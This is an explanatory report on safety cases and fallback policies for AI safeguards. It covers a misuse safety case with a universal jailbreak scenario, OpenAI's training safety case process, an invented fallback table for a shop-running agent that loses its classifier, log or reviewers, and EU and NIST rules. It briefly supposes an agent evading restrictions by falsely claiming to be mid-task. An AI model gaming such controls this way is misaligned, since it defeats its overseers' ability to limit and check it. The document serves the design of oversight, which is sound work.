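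Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an invented example. An AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and its developer relies on refusals, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

- The only serious danger is that the assistant helps novices along one particular route to harm.
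- This danger stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will remain in place and keep working.

To support the second claim, the developer pays a red team to get round the safeguards and measures how long this takes. Suppose a novice needs answers to 30 dangerous requests and could get three a day from an unprotected assistant. The work takes ten days. If evading the safeguards takes another 20, the novice needs 30 days for the same chance of success, and many will give up first. The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

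**risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success**

The average accounts for how long different people are willing to keep trying. The assistant's contribution is the difference in this risk with and without the assistant.

An outage contradicts the third claim, but Clymer and colleagues also calculate what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In their simulation, someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for any request. The risk climbs and would pass T after three months, but the developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it stays below T. This one-month deadline works like an allowed outage time, although the developer bases it on how slowly the harm develops. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and recommend that developers practise their response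 before release.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt harm. This assumption is weak because news of a working jailbreak could attract more of them. If risk rose steadily and five times as fast, the three months would shrink to about 18 days, and a one-month response would be too slow. The example also defines an attempt as more than two weeks of effort. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem and call their model a toy with very uncertain inputs. Their work therefore supports a delayed response for slow threats, such as a novice learning over months to make a dangerous pathogen, but not for an agent that can delete a database in a second.

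OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

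*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process should work. Someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

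Two of these rules improve on what happened in September. The automatic pause doesn't depend on a person deciding under pressure, and the plan for affected runs recognizes that a flaw found in one may also affect the others. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI also required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

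Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, rejects safety cases as the main way to control the pace of AI development. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

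This objection is strong against a claim that a powerful model is safe, but a fallback policy can rest on a narrower claim. The developer might argue only that an agent without its classifier, limited to reading files without network access, is no more dangerous than the same agent in normal operation. Evidence about permissions and network barriers can support that comparison. The comparison does not justify running a service whose normal risk is already too high, and the developer still needs someone independent to check that the restrictions work.

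### An illustrative fallback table

One example is an agent that runs an online shop. It answers customers, changes prices and stock records, issues refunds and updates the website. A classifier screens every action that changes something, a log records all actions, and human reviewers approve large refunds and changes to the live website. The table shows a possible fallback policy for this service. Its numbers are invented, and a real company would have to calculate its own.

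| Safeguard lost | Permitted scope | Limit | Compensating measure | Tasks already under way | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action classifier | Reading, drafting, and edits to a copy of the records | 200 actions per task; 2 hours in total | A fixed list of allowed commands; no outside network; messages wait in an outbox | A person approves a closing script written in advance | The classifier blocks 50 test actions sent by the normal route, then screens all held work |
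| Activity log | Reading only, to finish current tasks | 20 actions per task; 10 minutes in total | A temporary record that the agent cannot alter | A person runs the closing script and notes each step | Test entries appear in the log, and staff find no gaps after adding the temporary record |
| Human reviewers | Everything that does not need their approval | 50 actions waiting, or 8 hours | Other actions wait in a queue; an on-call manager decides urgent ones | The manager decides whether to finish or reverse the task | Reviewers return and clear the queue at their normal pace |
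| Any two of these | No new actions by the agent | None | The shop's staff take over | Staff finish or reverse the task by hand | Both exit conditions |

The policy limits the agent more tightly when the log is out of service than when the classifier is, although a log doesn't block anything. Without the log, staff cannot screen the agent's work afterwards or find out what went wrong, which weakens several other safeguards. For a similar reason, OpenAI's training guidelines call for records that nobody can alter.

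When the reviewers are away, having the classifier approve their cases would add no protection, because the classifier has already screened these actions.

The column on tasks under way is there because stopping partway can do more harm than continuing without the safeguard. Suppose the classifier fails while the agent has the shop's website offline for an update. Each hour offline costs £2,000, and the classifier is likely to be down for two hours, so waiting costs £4,000. Bringing the site back takes three actions. If one unscreened action in 100,000 does £1 million of damage, the expected cost is £10 per action, or £30 to finish. Even if harm were a hundred times as likely, finishing would cost £3,000, which is still slightly better than waiting. As in the break-even calculation for reactors, the better choice depends on how long the repair will take.

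The calculation fails if an attacker already controls the agent, because the three actions may then be the attack. The table therefore relies on a closing script or a person, rather than the agent, to decide how to finish. The agent also should not decide which tasks count as half finished, because it could then avoid any restriction by claiming to be in the middle of one. The company can avoid much of the problem by testing the classifier immediately before any task that would be dangerous to interrupt, and by preparing a way to reverse each of those tasks.

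### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring such a policy. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, says high-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include redundancy such as "backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or it goes outside set boundaries.

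These systems must therefore be resilient, but a fail-safe plan is only one way to achieve this. Article 15(4) sets no time limit for running without a safeguard and no test for restarting. The explanatory note mentions safe interruption but gives no guidance for a task that has no safe stopping point.

An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply, which could add some of the missing detail. Many agent services will not count as high-risk, so Article 15 will not cover them.

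The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with other parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and covers the models rather than the products built on them. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work (European Commission, 2025). The law firm Kennedys explains that a provider must be able to show why a model's risks are acceptable. The provider must also reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the framework.

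A long failure of a major safeguard could be grounds for a reassessment, but a reassessment takes far longer than an agent needs to do harm. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also too long to control an outage. The law firm BCLP lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither deadline specifies whether a company should keep its service running in the meantime.

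The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its 2023 edition recommends that developers show that a system can fail safely, and that organisations make specific people responsible for overriding or switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This supports having a fallback and testing it. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company could follow the framework and still set its own limits for every row of the table.
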